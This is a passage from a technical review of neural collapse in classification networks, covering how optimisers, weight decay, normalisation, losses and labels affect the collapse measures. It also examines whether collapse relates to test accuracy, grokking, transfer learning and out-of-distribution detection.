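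Larger studies found the same ordering by depth. According to Súkeník and colleagues, He and Su reported that at the end of training the NC1 measure falls by a roughly constant factor from layer to layer. Rangamani and colleagues (2023) measured all the properties beyond the last layer in networks with biases, and *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) cites them as finding that NC1 holds at intermediate layers.

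*On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) varied the number of hidden layers in convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In networks deeper than a certain threshold, the nearest-class-mean rule classified the examples almost perfectly in all the top layers. Collapse also seemed to increase with depth.

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* reports that almost all of the reduction in within-class scatter (NC1) happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening with depth. The networks needed only their shallower layers for simple datasets but used all of their layers for harder ones.

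Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto tracked NC1 to NC4 through all six hidden layers of their networks, at initialisation, at several intermediate stages and in the terminal phase. Once training had begun, the NC1 measure was lower in deeper layers and fell at every layer as training continued.

Their NC2 values also bear on the low-rank objection. For ten classes, the distance from the simplex pattern would be 0.71 if the last hidden layer had the paired arrangement and 0.56 if it had the graph solution. The measured values on the three ten-class datasets were between 0.19 and 0.27, so these networks ended much closer to the simplex than to either alternative. The networks had no shortcuts, but they were very wide and had weak weight decay, both of which make collapse more likely in the deep models.

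## Experiments that change the training recipe

If collapse is the minimum of the training loss, how training reaches it should matter little. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* reached this conclusion from runs with SGD, Adam and LBFGS, all with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. Few researchers had tested it on other recipes. Kothapalli observed that most studies used SGD with momentum, and Mixon and colleagues had left open what Adam would do. Later experiments changed the optimiser, the form of weight decay, the normalisation, the loss and the labels, and several of these changes prevent at least one of the four properties from appearing.

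### Optimisers and the form of weight decay

Zhao and colleagues trained two nine-layer image networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. They used SGD, Adam and Signum, each with either coupled or decoupled weight decay; the decoupled versions are called SGDW, AdamW and SignumW. Signum moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction set by the sign of its averaged gradient. For each combination of network, dataset and optimiser, they tried three learning rates, six values of momentum and six strengths of weight decay, which makes 3,888 runs of 200 epochs each. The analysis covers only the runs that reached 99% training accuracy, about 2,500 in total.

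A ResNet9 trained on Fashion-MNIST with the 2020 recipe ended with these values:

| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | decoupled | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

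In every pair, the coupled version collapsed further. NC3 here is the unsquared distance between the normalised Wᵀ and M, which is about 1.41 when their orientations are unrelated. The final weights of the SignumW network were therefore no better aligned with the class means than at initialisation.

A single recipe is an unfair comparison, because the same strength of weight decay acts differently in different optimisers. Zhao and colleagues also picked out the run with the lowest NC3 for each optimiser:

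| Optimiser | Strength of weight decay | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 5 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

SGDW now has the lowest NC3, so decoupled decay does not prevent collapse by itself. AdamW has by far the highest, even with a weight decay a hundred times stronger than Adam's. Its high NC3 comes from combining decoupled decay with an optimiser that rescales its gradients.

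To isolate the cause, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 on MNIST with a hybrid of Adam and AdamW that applies part of the weight decay in coupled form, as in Adam, and the rest in decoupled form, as in AdamW. They kept the total weight decay at 0.0005 and the momentum at 0.9. As the coupled share grew, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly. This is the cleanest evidence that the form of weight decay matters, since nothing else differed between the runs. The experiment also shows that a recipe can change the geometry of the last layer a great deal while barely changing validation accuracy.

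The gap between Adam and AdamW persisted in several checks. Training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 lowered NC1 and NC2 for some AdamW runs but barely changed NC3. In a model with free features, ten classes and 10,000 examples, NC3 stayed at least ten times higher with AdamW than with Adam or SGD. The gap also appeared in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The results are less clear for a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. As weight decay increased, NC3 fell and then rose again with both optimisers, and the analysis included runs with training accuracies as low as 50%, far from the terminal phase.

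### The sum of the weight rows

The explanation for this gap starts from NC0, the condition that the rows of W sum to zero. Zhao and colleagues derive it from NC2 and NC3 together, but NC3 alone is enough. The centred class means sum to zero in any arrangement, so M1 = 0, where 1 is the column of K ones. NC3 states that Wᵀ/‖W‖_F − M/‖M‖_F → 0, and multiplying by 1 gives

Wᵀ1/‖W‖_F → 0.

The left-hand side is the sum of the weight rows, relative to the size of W. If this stays large, NC3 fails regardless of the class means. Consistent with this, across 399 runs of ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST, a linear fit on NC0 accounts for 73% of the variation in NC3, and the link with NC1 and NC2 is weaker.

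The row sum is also much easier to follow through training than the other measures. For a single training example, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to w_c is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and y_c is its entry in the one-hot label. The probabilities and the label entries each sum to one, so the gradients of the K rows sum to zero. Therefore, under SGD, only weight decay can change the row sum, whatever the network below the last layer.

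Each step of SGDW multiplies the row sum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decoupled weight decay. We can check this against the first table. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an epoch has 469 batches of 128. With the 2020 values of η = 0.0679 and λ = 5×10⁻⁴, and two tenfold cuts in the learning rate, the formula predicts that the row sum falls by 69% in 200 epochs. Zhao and colleagues measured a fall of 68.9%.

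Coupled decay works faster because it accumulates in the momentum and is applied again in later steps. For small ηλ, the weights shrink by a fraction of about ηλ/(1−β) per step, where β is the momentum coefficient. With β = 0.9, that is ten times the rate of SGDW, and the row sum in the SGD run fell by more than 99.5%. Much of the difference between SGD and SGDW in the first table therefore comes from SGD's stronger effective decay, which explains why SGDW caught up once its decay was increased.

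Zhao and colleagues found that more momentum lowered the collapse measures at any fixed, non-zero weight decay. Two runs with momentum 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost the same training loss but clearly different collapse measures. They conclude that momentum does more than make the loss fall faster. However, momentum also multiplies the effective step size by 1/(1−β). Because the two runs had the same learning rate, the effective steps were about three times as large with momentum 0.9, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of momentum from that of step size.

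### Why decoupled decay fails with sign descent

Because Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, its steps depend mostly on the gradients' signs. Without running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by η. Zhao and colleagues analysed this special case. They fixed the features at a perfect simplex, with one example per class and d = K, and trained only W, starting from zero.

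By symmetry, each weight row starts to grow towards its own class and away from the others. The gradient is negative on the diagonal of W and positive everywhere else, and stays so throughout training, because a predicted probability always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Its sign is therefore the constant matrix J − 2I, where J is the K × K matrix of ones. With decoupled decay, the update is

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η(J − 2I),

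which converges to

W = (2I − J)/λ.

Every diagonal entry is 1/λ and every other entry is −1/λ. Each column then sums to (2 − K)/λ. Dividing the squared length of the row sum by K gives

(K − 2)²/λ²,

which is zero only for two classes. The loss gradient pushes hard on the diagonal and gently elsewhere, but the sign throws this difference away, so one large positive push and K − 1 small negative ones all end at the same size.

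Coupled decay adds λW to the gradient before the optimiser takes the sign. Let the diagonal entries of W be a and the others −b, and let the loss gradient have size ψ off the diagonal and (K−1)ψ on it. At first, both a and b grow by η per step, as before. But b stops growing when λb reaches ψ, while a continues until λa reaches (K−1)ψ. At that point a = (K−1)b, so the row sum is zero. NC0 therefore rises and then falls, and it vanishes if the learning rate shrinks to zero on a suitable schedule. The paper's overview table swaps the results for the two kinds of decay, but the theorems and their proofs are clear.

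The limit under decoupled decay is a less serious failure than it may seem. The average row of W is a multiple of the vector of ones, which is perpendicular to every feature in this model, so it affects neither the scores nor the loss. Subtracting it from every row leaves 2(I − J/K)/λ, a perfect simplex aligned with the class means. But NC3 compares the means with W without this subtraction, and the cosine between the two normalised matrices is only 2√(K−1)/K. This is 0.6 for ten classes, which gives an NC3 distance of 0.89, and 0.06 for a thousand classes. A measure based on the product WM would show perfect alignment.

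The theorem covers only one orientation of the features. Rotating the simplex would change which gradient entries are positive, and therefore the limit, because taking signs treats each coordinate separately. The theorem also leaves out the training of the features and the averaging in AdamW. In the trained networks, though, the smallest singular value of W grew during training with AdamW and SignumW. This fits the mechanism, since the rows of W can sum to zero only if W has a singular value of zero.

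### Partial collapse and NC4

The best AdamW run had the lowest NC2 of the four optimisers and tied for the lowest NC1, but its NC3 distance was 0.49. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.88 between the normalised Wᵀ and M, compared with 0.99 for Adam. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse, and it shows that the four properties don't always appear together. Based on the sign-descent model, this may happen because the features collapse normally while the weights keep a component that does not affect the loss.

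Researchers who measure only NC1 and NC2 would miss this. Rupa trained a small vision transformer on MNIST with AdamW and found a trace ratio of about 0.02 and an average cosine error of about 0.05. These values suggest collapse but do not establish NC3. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret NC3 values. Zhao and colleagues note that an earlier study by Harun and colleagues took values around 0.5 with AdamW as evidence of collapse. They consider these values misleading because the row sum was growing.

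NC4 held in every run whose training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other three measures, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as redundant. They measure it on test features, where the classifier need not agree with the nearest-mean rule. In the sign-descent limit, NC4 can hold on test features without NC3 because the leftover component is the same in every weight row and so changes no decision. NC4 is therefore a poor test of whether an optimiser produces the full geometry.

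### Training without weight decay

Zhao and colleagues conclude that weight decay is essential for collapse in practice. They trained a ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST with SGD and no weight decay, and it classified every training image correctly within 40 epochs. After 2,000 epochs, its lowest NC1, NC2 and NC3 measures were still about 0.2, 0.55 and 0.7. With weight decay, they reached 0.02, 0.2 and 0.13 within 200 epochs. *Neural Collapse in Deep Homogeneous Classifiers and the Role of Weight Decay* analyzes deep networks trained with MSE and goes further, stating that collapse cannot occur without weight decay.

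This seems to contradict the proof by Garrod and colleagues that cross-entropy without penalties converges to collapse. Most of the conflict arises because the proof describes the limit of training, while the experiments cover the first few hundred epochs. Without weight decay, SGD leaves the sum of W's rows at its initial value, so NC3 can hold only if W grows so large that this sum becomes negligible beside it. Cross-entropy does make W grow forever, but so slowly that in the CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues, a constant row sum would only have halved relative to W between epochs 50 and 4,000. Weight decay shrinks the row sum exponentially.

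MSE is different because the weights stop growing once the scores match the labels, so growth cannot make the remnants of initialisation negligible. These remnants include scatter in the features perpendicular to the weight rows. Small initial weights, which Mixon and colleagues assumed, keep the remnants small, but only a penalty removes them from an arbitrary start. In this setting, it is fair to call the penalty necessary for exact collapse that does not depend on the initial weights.

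Weight decay can be too strong. Many of the strongest settings that Zhao and colleagues tried stopped their networks from fitting the data at all. Rupa tested four strengths of coupled decay on a fully connected network with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST with Adam, first with cross-entropy and then with MSE. The trace ratio fell below 0.01 in all runs with strengths between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, after 290 to 380 epochs on average. At 5×10⁻⁴ it stalled at about 0.03 in all three runs. The 2020 networks collapsed with SGD at the same strength, so the useful range depends on the rest of the training recipe.

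### Batch normalisation and the length of the features

The theory with free features penalises the features directly, which ordinary training does not do. Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, showed that batch normalisation just before the last layer can supply this penalty. Their version omits the usual learned offset, so it gives each feature coordinate mean zero and a learned standard deviation γ_k. The average squared length of a feature vector is then the sum of the γ_k², so weight decay on γ limits the features as the direct penalty does in the theory.

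Their theorem covers networks that are close to the optimum instead of exactly at it. Suppose the penalised cross-entropy is within ε of its minimum. Then for most classes, the average cosine between features of the same class is at least

1 − O((K/λ)^{O(K)} √ε),

and for most pairs of classes, the average cosine between features of different classes is at most −1/(K−1) plus a similar term in ε^{1/6}. The result does not depend on the optimiser. A larger λ gives a tighter guarantee, but the numbers are of no practical use. For ten classes and λ = 5×10⁻⁴, K/λ is 20,000, and an exponent of ten would make the factor about 10⁴³.

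Pan and Cao trained fully connected networks on synthetic data with four classes, and VGG networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with weight decay between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². They measured collapse for the worst class and the worst pair of classes as well as the averages, which can hide a few classes that have not collapsed. With batch normalisation, collapse strengthened steadily as weight decay increased, as long as the network still fitted its data. Without batch normalisation, collapse was unstable or weakened.

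On ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with small images and a thousand classes, a ResNet behaved as predicted but two VGG networks did not. In the VGG networks, stronger weight decay drew the features of each class together but also brought different classes closer to one another, so NC1 improved while NC2 got worse. Pan and Cao attribute this to optimisation difficulties that their theorem does not account for.

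Pan and Cao also fixed γ at constants between 0.02 and 1 in the synthetic experiments. Smaller values, which make features shorter, generally gave stronger collapse. The exception was a six-layer network on the easiest data, which collapsed almost perfectly at every value. In the abstract of the journal version, Pan and Cao (2026) keep the claims about batch normalisation, weight decay and loss but no longer mention feature length.

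In a small single-author study, mostly with three random seeds per setting, Rupa measured the average length of the feature vectors at the first epoch when the trace ratio fell below the threshold for collapse. In 12 runs of the five-layer network on MNIST, this length averaged 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Depth, width and weight decay changed how long collapse took but had little effect on the length, as long as the threshold stayed the same. The architecture had a much larger effect. A 20-layer ResNet collapsed at a length of 5.87 on MNIST and 1.52 on CIFAR-10.

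To test whether the features' average length causes collapse, Rupa multiplied the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 at the switch to MSE. The features then started with average lengths of 4.9 and 48.7, compared with 16.2 in the unaltered network. All three groups collapsed at similar times and at lengths between 1.05 and 1.10. Rupa concludes that the length marks the collapsed state but does not trigger it.

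A simple calculation explains a length close to one. The MSE target for the correct class is 1. If the features form a simplex, and each feature vector and its weight row have the same length r, the score for the correct class is r², and the loss is lowest when r is about √((K−1)/K), or 0.95 for ten classes. The threshold for the fully connected network therefore seems to reflect mainly the size of the MSE targets. The calculation does not depend on the architecture, so it cannot explain the ResNet's 5.87.

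With cross-entropy alone, the features never became that short. In the 600-epoch run whose trace ratio stalled above 0.076, their average length stayed between 11 and 25. This was a single run, using Adam and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴. Zhao and colleagues obtained strong collapse with Adam and cross-entropy at higher weight decay, so the stall is better evidence about this recipe than about the loss.

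Rupa also compared activation functions. Networks with ReLU, or with leaky ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero, reached a trace ratio of 0.01. Those with tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, reached only 0.05. With SiLU, another smooth relative, the ratio levelled off at around 0.05 after 1,000 epochs of training with MSE loss. The choice of activation affects how far NC1 proceeds, at least in this one small network.

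### Losses that fix the lengths

Koromilas and colleagues tried a more drastic remedy, removing length from the problem by dividing every feature vector and every weight row by its length. They also dropped the biases. The score for a class is then the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and that class's weight row, divided by a constant called the temperature. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by changing angles, not by making vectors longer.

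Applying cross-entropy to these scores gives an existing loss called NormFace, which compares each feature vector with the K weight rows. Koromilas and colleagues reversed the comparison in their loss NTCE, which compares the weight row of an example's class with every feature vector in the batch. This gives many more than K contrasts, but some of the vectors belong to the same class, and pushing them away from their own weight row works against NC1. A second loss, NONL, leaves out these same-class vectors. In a model with free features and balanced data, every global minimum of each of the three losses is collapsed.

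The losses made a large difference in an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Measure on training data | Full collapse | Cross-entropy | NTCE | NONL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the class means | 99 | 57.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Mean squared distance, feature to own weight row | 0 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Distance between features of the same class | 0 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The effective rank measures how many directions the class means spread over, and it reaches K − 1 only if they spread equally over K − 1 directions, as in a simplex. With cross-entropy, the means were far from a simplex. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy reached 8.6 out of 9. These results support the view that freely varying lengths make it harder for cross-entropy to reach a simplex, particularly when there are many classes. NONL raised test accuracy over cross-entropy by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage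 points on four benchmarks.

Koromilas and colleagues also report the effective rank of the scatter within each class as evidence for NC1. This is less convincing than the distances between features of the same class, because effective rank counts the directions of the scatter and ignores its size. It would not change if the scatter shrank a thousandfold in every direction.

### Wrong labels and mixed images

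A network can memorise random labels and still collapse on its training data. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, asked what happens to unseen images of the same classes when only some training labels are wrong. They took two classes from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels with random ones. With two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so at most about 20% of the labels were wrong. They trained networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 units, ten times per setting.

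Nguyen and colleagues measured memorisation by how far the network moves mislabelled training examples from the average test image of their true class. They also computed NC1 on test images and called its increase dilation. On all four datasets, the square root of the test NC1 rose roughly linearly with memorisation until memorisation became large. To separate a mislabelled image from the images it resembles, the network has to treat similar inputs differently, which also scatters the features of test images.

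Label smoothing led to less memorisation than plain cross-entropy at the same noise level, and to higher test accuracy in nearly all settings. The relationship between memorisation and dilation was the same for both losses but different for MSE. The experiments used two classes, for which NC2 holds automatically, so they bear only on NC1.

The same work extends the theory to features that cannot be negative, such as those after a ReLU. If d ≥ K and the penalties and smoothing are not too strong, every global minimum of the model with free features has identical features within each class, perpendicular class means of equal length, and weight rows that are multiples of the centred means. NC1, NC2 and NC3 therefore all hold in this case, which the earlier theorem for unrestricted features did not cover.

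Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and flipping, keeps the features of a class scattered, but mixup can also change the arrangement they converge to. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions, so a mixture of 30% cat and 70% dog has the label 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) examined the last-layer features of networks trained this way with cross-entropy. The features settled into a distinctive arrangement, in which a mixed image's feature vector does not simply lie on the line between the two class means, as it might with MSE loss. Assuming that the weight rows form a simplex, the paper also derived the features that minimize the mixup loss in a model with free features. NC1 has no direct counterpart for mixed images, because a blend of two classes has no single class mean to collapse to.

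## Collapse on unseen data and its effect on accuracy

Most of the measurements so far describe the features of training images, but a classifier has to label new images correctly. Papers on neural collapse make three separate claims about new data: that the features of test images also collapse, that collapse correlates with better test accuracy, and that collapse causes the improvement. Collapse on the training set does not guarantee test accuracy, since networks trained on random labels also collapsed.

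### Accuracy and robustness in the 2020 networks

Papyan and colleagues compared the test accuracy of their 21 published networks at the first epoch with zero training error and at the last epoch. Accuracy rose in 18 networks and fell in three, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points and a mean gain of 0.50. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
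| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Three networks account for more than four fifths of the total gain, and the other 18 gained 0.10 points on average. Two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, got worse, including the DenseNet, which fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. Selecting these networks by their final test accuracy also favours a gain, because it tends to pick runs that happened to finish well.

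They also measured robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to make the network misclassify it. For 100 test images per network, they used DeepFool to estimate the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and divided its length by the length of the image. Between the first epoch with zero error and the final epoch, this ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The mean is about ten times the median, which suggests that a few networks improved greatly and most only slightly.

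In these results, collapse and better test performance often appeared in the same epochs. This does not establish that collapse caused the improvement, because many other things change at the same time. The loss keeps falling, the margins of the training examples can keep growing, and the scheduled cuts in the learning rate may raise test accuracy by themselves. To separate these effects, researchers have to change the degree of collapse and keep the rest of training the same. Zhao and colleagues came close to this when they compared Adam with AdamW, and validation accuracy barely changed. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) notes that the gain in accuracy during the terminal phase also had no rigorous theoretical support.

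Collapse on clean images also does not show whether a network is robust. Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found that small adversarial perturbations destroy the simplex formed by clean images, because the perturbed images move from one corner to another. Networks trained to resist such perturbations collapse too, and their clean and perturbed images form aligned simplices.

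### Whether test features collapse

The original definition of NC1 is a limit in training time for a fixed training set. Hui and colleagues kept that limit when they extended NC1 to new data. For every size of training set, the features of new inputs must converge as training continues, and there are two versions of the condition:

- In weak test collapse, there are K distinct points, and the feature vector of every new input converges to one of them.
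- In strong test collapse, it converges to the point that belongs to the input's most probable class.

Strong test collapse is practically impossible. It would have to hold even for a network trained on only ten examples, and the point a new image's features reached would then determine the best possible answer for that image. Ten photographs would therefore be enough to train a classifier as accurate as ambiguous images allow.

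Weak test collapse requires the network to map a continuous range of images to K isolated points, but the classifications need not be correct. Hui and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to achieve this. A designer could easily do so by adding layers that replace the features with a one-hot code of the network's own decision. The network would still make exactly the same mistakes, so weak test collapse does not by itself improve accuracy.

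Hui and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked three versions of the trace ratio. On the training images, the ratio appeared to approach zero. The strong test version measures the scatter of test features around the mean of their own class, and the weak version measures it around ten centres that a clustering algorithm finds without using the labels. Neither approached zero, though the weak ratio was smaller. Hui and colleagues also measured the strong ratio for the other networks and datasets in their repetition of the 2020 study, and it did not become negligible in any of them.

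A short calculation shows why the strong ratio cannot vanish while a network still makes errors. Suppose every test feature lands exactly on a corner of a simplex, but a share e of each class lands on the wrong corners, evenly spread. The strong ratio is then

1/(1 − eK/(K−1))² − 1.

The 2020 ResNet misclassified 10.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, so its strong ratio would be 0.28 even if weak test collapse were complete. Its MNIST counterpart, with 0.29% error, would have a ratio of 0.006. The strong ratio partly reflects test error, so its correlation with accuracy is weak evidence that collapse improves accuracy.

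Hui and colleagues varied the size of the training set. Larger sets left more scatter in the training features but less in the test features, and gave better test accuracy. They likewise caution against taking this as evidence that test collapse improves accuracy, since any network with lower test error needs less noisy features. Because scatter in the training and test features moved in opposite directions, training collapse at the end of a run is a poor guide to test collapse.

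Papyan, Han and Donoho, who described neural collapse in 2020, told AIhub that they do observe it on test data, "but at a much slower rate". Hui and colleagues found that the scatter of test features levels off well above zero. The scatter can fall for a long time before it levels off, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse.

### Collapse and delayed generalisation

In most training runs, training and test accuracy rise together, which makes it hard to tell what improves test accuracy. In grokking, however, a network first memorises its training set while test accuracy stays low, and test accuracy rises only much later, often after many thousands of further steps. Sakamoto and Sato (2025) argue in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* that NC1 accounts for the delay.

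The first step bounds the test error by the scatter of features over all possible inputs, not only the training examples. Let v be the variance of the features of one class, and let m be the distance from that class's mean to the boundary with a wrong class. The probability that a new example falls on the wrong side is at most

1/(1 + m²/v),

and the total error is at most the sum over the wrong classes. With ten classes and every boundary ten standard deviations from the class mean, the bound is 9/101, or about 9%. Smaller v gives a tighter bound as long as the means stay apart.

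Next, they bound the difference between v and the corresponding variance on the training set. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, multiplied by a factor that depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices.

The last step adapts the theorem of Jacot and colleagues. In that theorem, the network fits its training set quickly, but the scatter takes time proportional to 1/λ to become small, where λ is the weight decay. With weak weight decay, the network can therefore collapse long after it fits the training set.

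Sakamoto and Sato tested this on MNIST with a four-layer network whose initial weights were eight times larger than usual, a known way to produce grokking. After 100,000 steps, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88%. They tried several strengths of weight decay, with five random seeds each. The training scatter fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted its data, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Experiments with convolutional networks and transformers gave further support.

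The experiments fit the explanation, but the theory does not prove it. The last theorem gives only an upper bound on the time at which the scatter becomes small, so the scatter could become small much earlier. The explanation also depends mostly on its second step. With random labels, the training scatter vanishes just as it does with real ones, but the features of new images cannot cluster by labels assigned at random. The factor that depends on the weights must then be large, so this factor, not collapse on the training set, distinguishes networks that generalise from those that do not.

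The theorem of Wu and Mondelli on test error does not derive it from NC1 either.

A second study of grokking found a different order of events. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. Their collapse measure, based on the class-distance normalised variance, dropped sharply when the network began to generalise, but it was already falling while the network was memorising. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the timing alone does not show whether collapse causes the late rise in accuracy.

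### Preventing collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues therefore intervened directly. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the loss

cross-entropy − λ · (class-distance normalised variance, summed over pairs of classes),

where λ here is the strength of the new term. The optimiser now reduces the loss by spreading out the features of each class and moving the class means closer together. The measure fell briefly and then rose throughout training, and the angles between class means drifted away from those of a simplex. Training and validation accuracy stayed the same as in the ordinary run.

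This is the best causal evidence, because the experiment changed collapse on purpose. It shows that a network can reach ordinary accuracy without NC1 or NC2, at least for one architecture and one dataset. Collapse may still help in other settings, such as grokking, where the same test was not run. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) also trained a ResNet with a term that suppresses collapse, and reports that a geometric measure of the network's scores tracked generalisation with or without collapse.

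Hui and colleagues had already pointed to common cases in which a model is accurate without collapsing. A model trained on each example at most once never fits its training set, so it cannot collapse on that set, yet it can be as accurate as a model trained to zero error. Many models trained on very large collections of internet text use each example at most once.

Han, Adilova and colleagues propose that accuracy on unseen data depends on the flatness of the loss, meaning how little it changes when the last-layer weights move, relative to the size of those weights. When they penalised flat solutions throughout training, a ten-layer ResNet reached about 60% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of about 78%. They also proved that when NC1 to NC4 all hold, their measure of flatness, which is lower for a flatter loss, has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. Collapse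 would then be one way to reach a flat loss, which could explain why it often accompanies good accuracy. However, weight decay stops the weights from growing indefinitely, so the bound may not become small in networks that use it.

### Transfer to new classes

Researchers often train a network on a large source dataset and reuse its features for another task. Collapse could help or hurt performance on that second task, and the evidence at first seems contradictory.

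Hui and colleagues give a simple case in which collapse on test data must hurt accuracy on a new task. If a network learns to sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, and its test features collapse completely, every test image has one of two feature vectors. A new classifier that uses only these features can give at most two different answers, so its accuracy on the original ten classes cannot exceed 20%.

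They tested milder versions of this case. On MNIST, a network with three hidden layers learned to separate odd digits from even ones. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet learned to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal. They saved the networks at different points in training, then retrained all the layers on new images to recognize the individual classes, ten for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10. Networks with stronger training collapse ended with lower accuracy on the new task.

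This experiment has the same weakness as the 2020 accuracy table, but in the opposite direction. The more collapsed networks had generally trained for longer, and long training on one task might make a network harder to retrain for reasons unrelated to collapse. The MNIST version also used only 500 images for retraining and 100 for testing. The argument about two feature vectors does not depend on either experiment, but it requires complete test collapse, which the same researchers never observed.

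Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion for few-shot learning, where the new task has only a handful of examples per class. Their theory measures NC1 by the class-distance normalised variance, written V here, and has three steps:

1. If V is small on the training examples of two source classes, it is also small on new examples of those classes, up to an error that shrinks roughly like 1/√n.
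2. If V is small on average over many source classes, it is also small for new classes, up to an error that shrinks roughly like 1/√K, where K is the number of source classes.
3. If V is small for the new classes, a nearest-class-mean rule with few examples makes few errors.

The second step needs two strong assumptions. The source and target classes must be random draws from the same collection of classes, and the network must keep the means of all possible classes at least a fixed distance apart. The animals-and-objects example breaks both conditions. It has only two source classes, and the target classes lie inside them, so features that solve the source task need not separate, say, cats from dogs.

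The bound in the third step is also loose. For a target task with K classes and n examples of each, the expected error is at most 16(K−1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes and five examples per class, this is 76.8V, so V must be below about 0.01 for the bound to improve on random guessing. If the features of each class scatter equally in all d dimensions, the factor (1 + 1/n) becomes (1/d + 1/n), and with d = 512, V must be below about 0.06.

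Galanti and colleagues tested the theory with wide ResNets and plain convolutional networks on three sets of small photographs and one of handwritten characters. They trained on between 5 and 60 source classes, froze the features and fitted a ridge regression to new five-class tasks. During training, V fell on the source training images, the source test images and the new classes, but it stayed relatively large on the new classes except for the handwritten characters.

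Training on more source classes raised V on the source images, but it lowered V on the new classes and improved few-shot accuracy. The networks that transferred best therefore had weaker collapse on the source classes at the end of training. This finding is closer to that of Hui and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Clustering of the new classes helped few-shot learning, and a large variety of source classes contributed more to that clustering than strong collapse on the source classes did.

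For networks trained with a learning-rate schedule, the researchers reported few-shot accuracy averaged over epochs 90 to 100, and also at whichever of the first 60 epochs had the best test accuracy on the source classes. The earlier networks did better in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. Training longer did not help transfer, although the paper does not report how much V changed between those epochs.

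### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A deployed classifier should reject images that belong to none of its classes. Tight clusters should make this easier, because an unfamiliar image is then more likely to fall in the empty space between them. But the same compression discards differences within a class that might be useful for a new task. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) studied both effects in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. In a VGG network trained on a hundred ImageNet classes, more collapsed layers tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at transferring to new datasets. Across the layers, the NC1 measure, which is lower when collapse is stronger, had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error.

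They then built networks with a separate part for each job. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, trains with an extra loss that pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. It also replaces batch normalisation with a method that rescales each image on its own. Both changes work against collapse. On top of the encoder sits a projector of two layers whose weights the researchers fixed as simplex ETFs to encourage collapse. For transfer, they trained a new classifier on frozen features. For detection, they set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, so the error is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. The results are averages over eight datasets:

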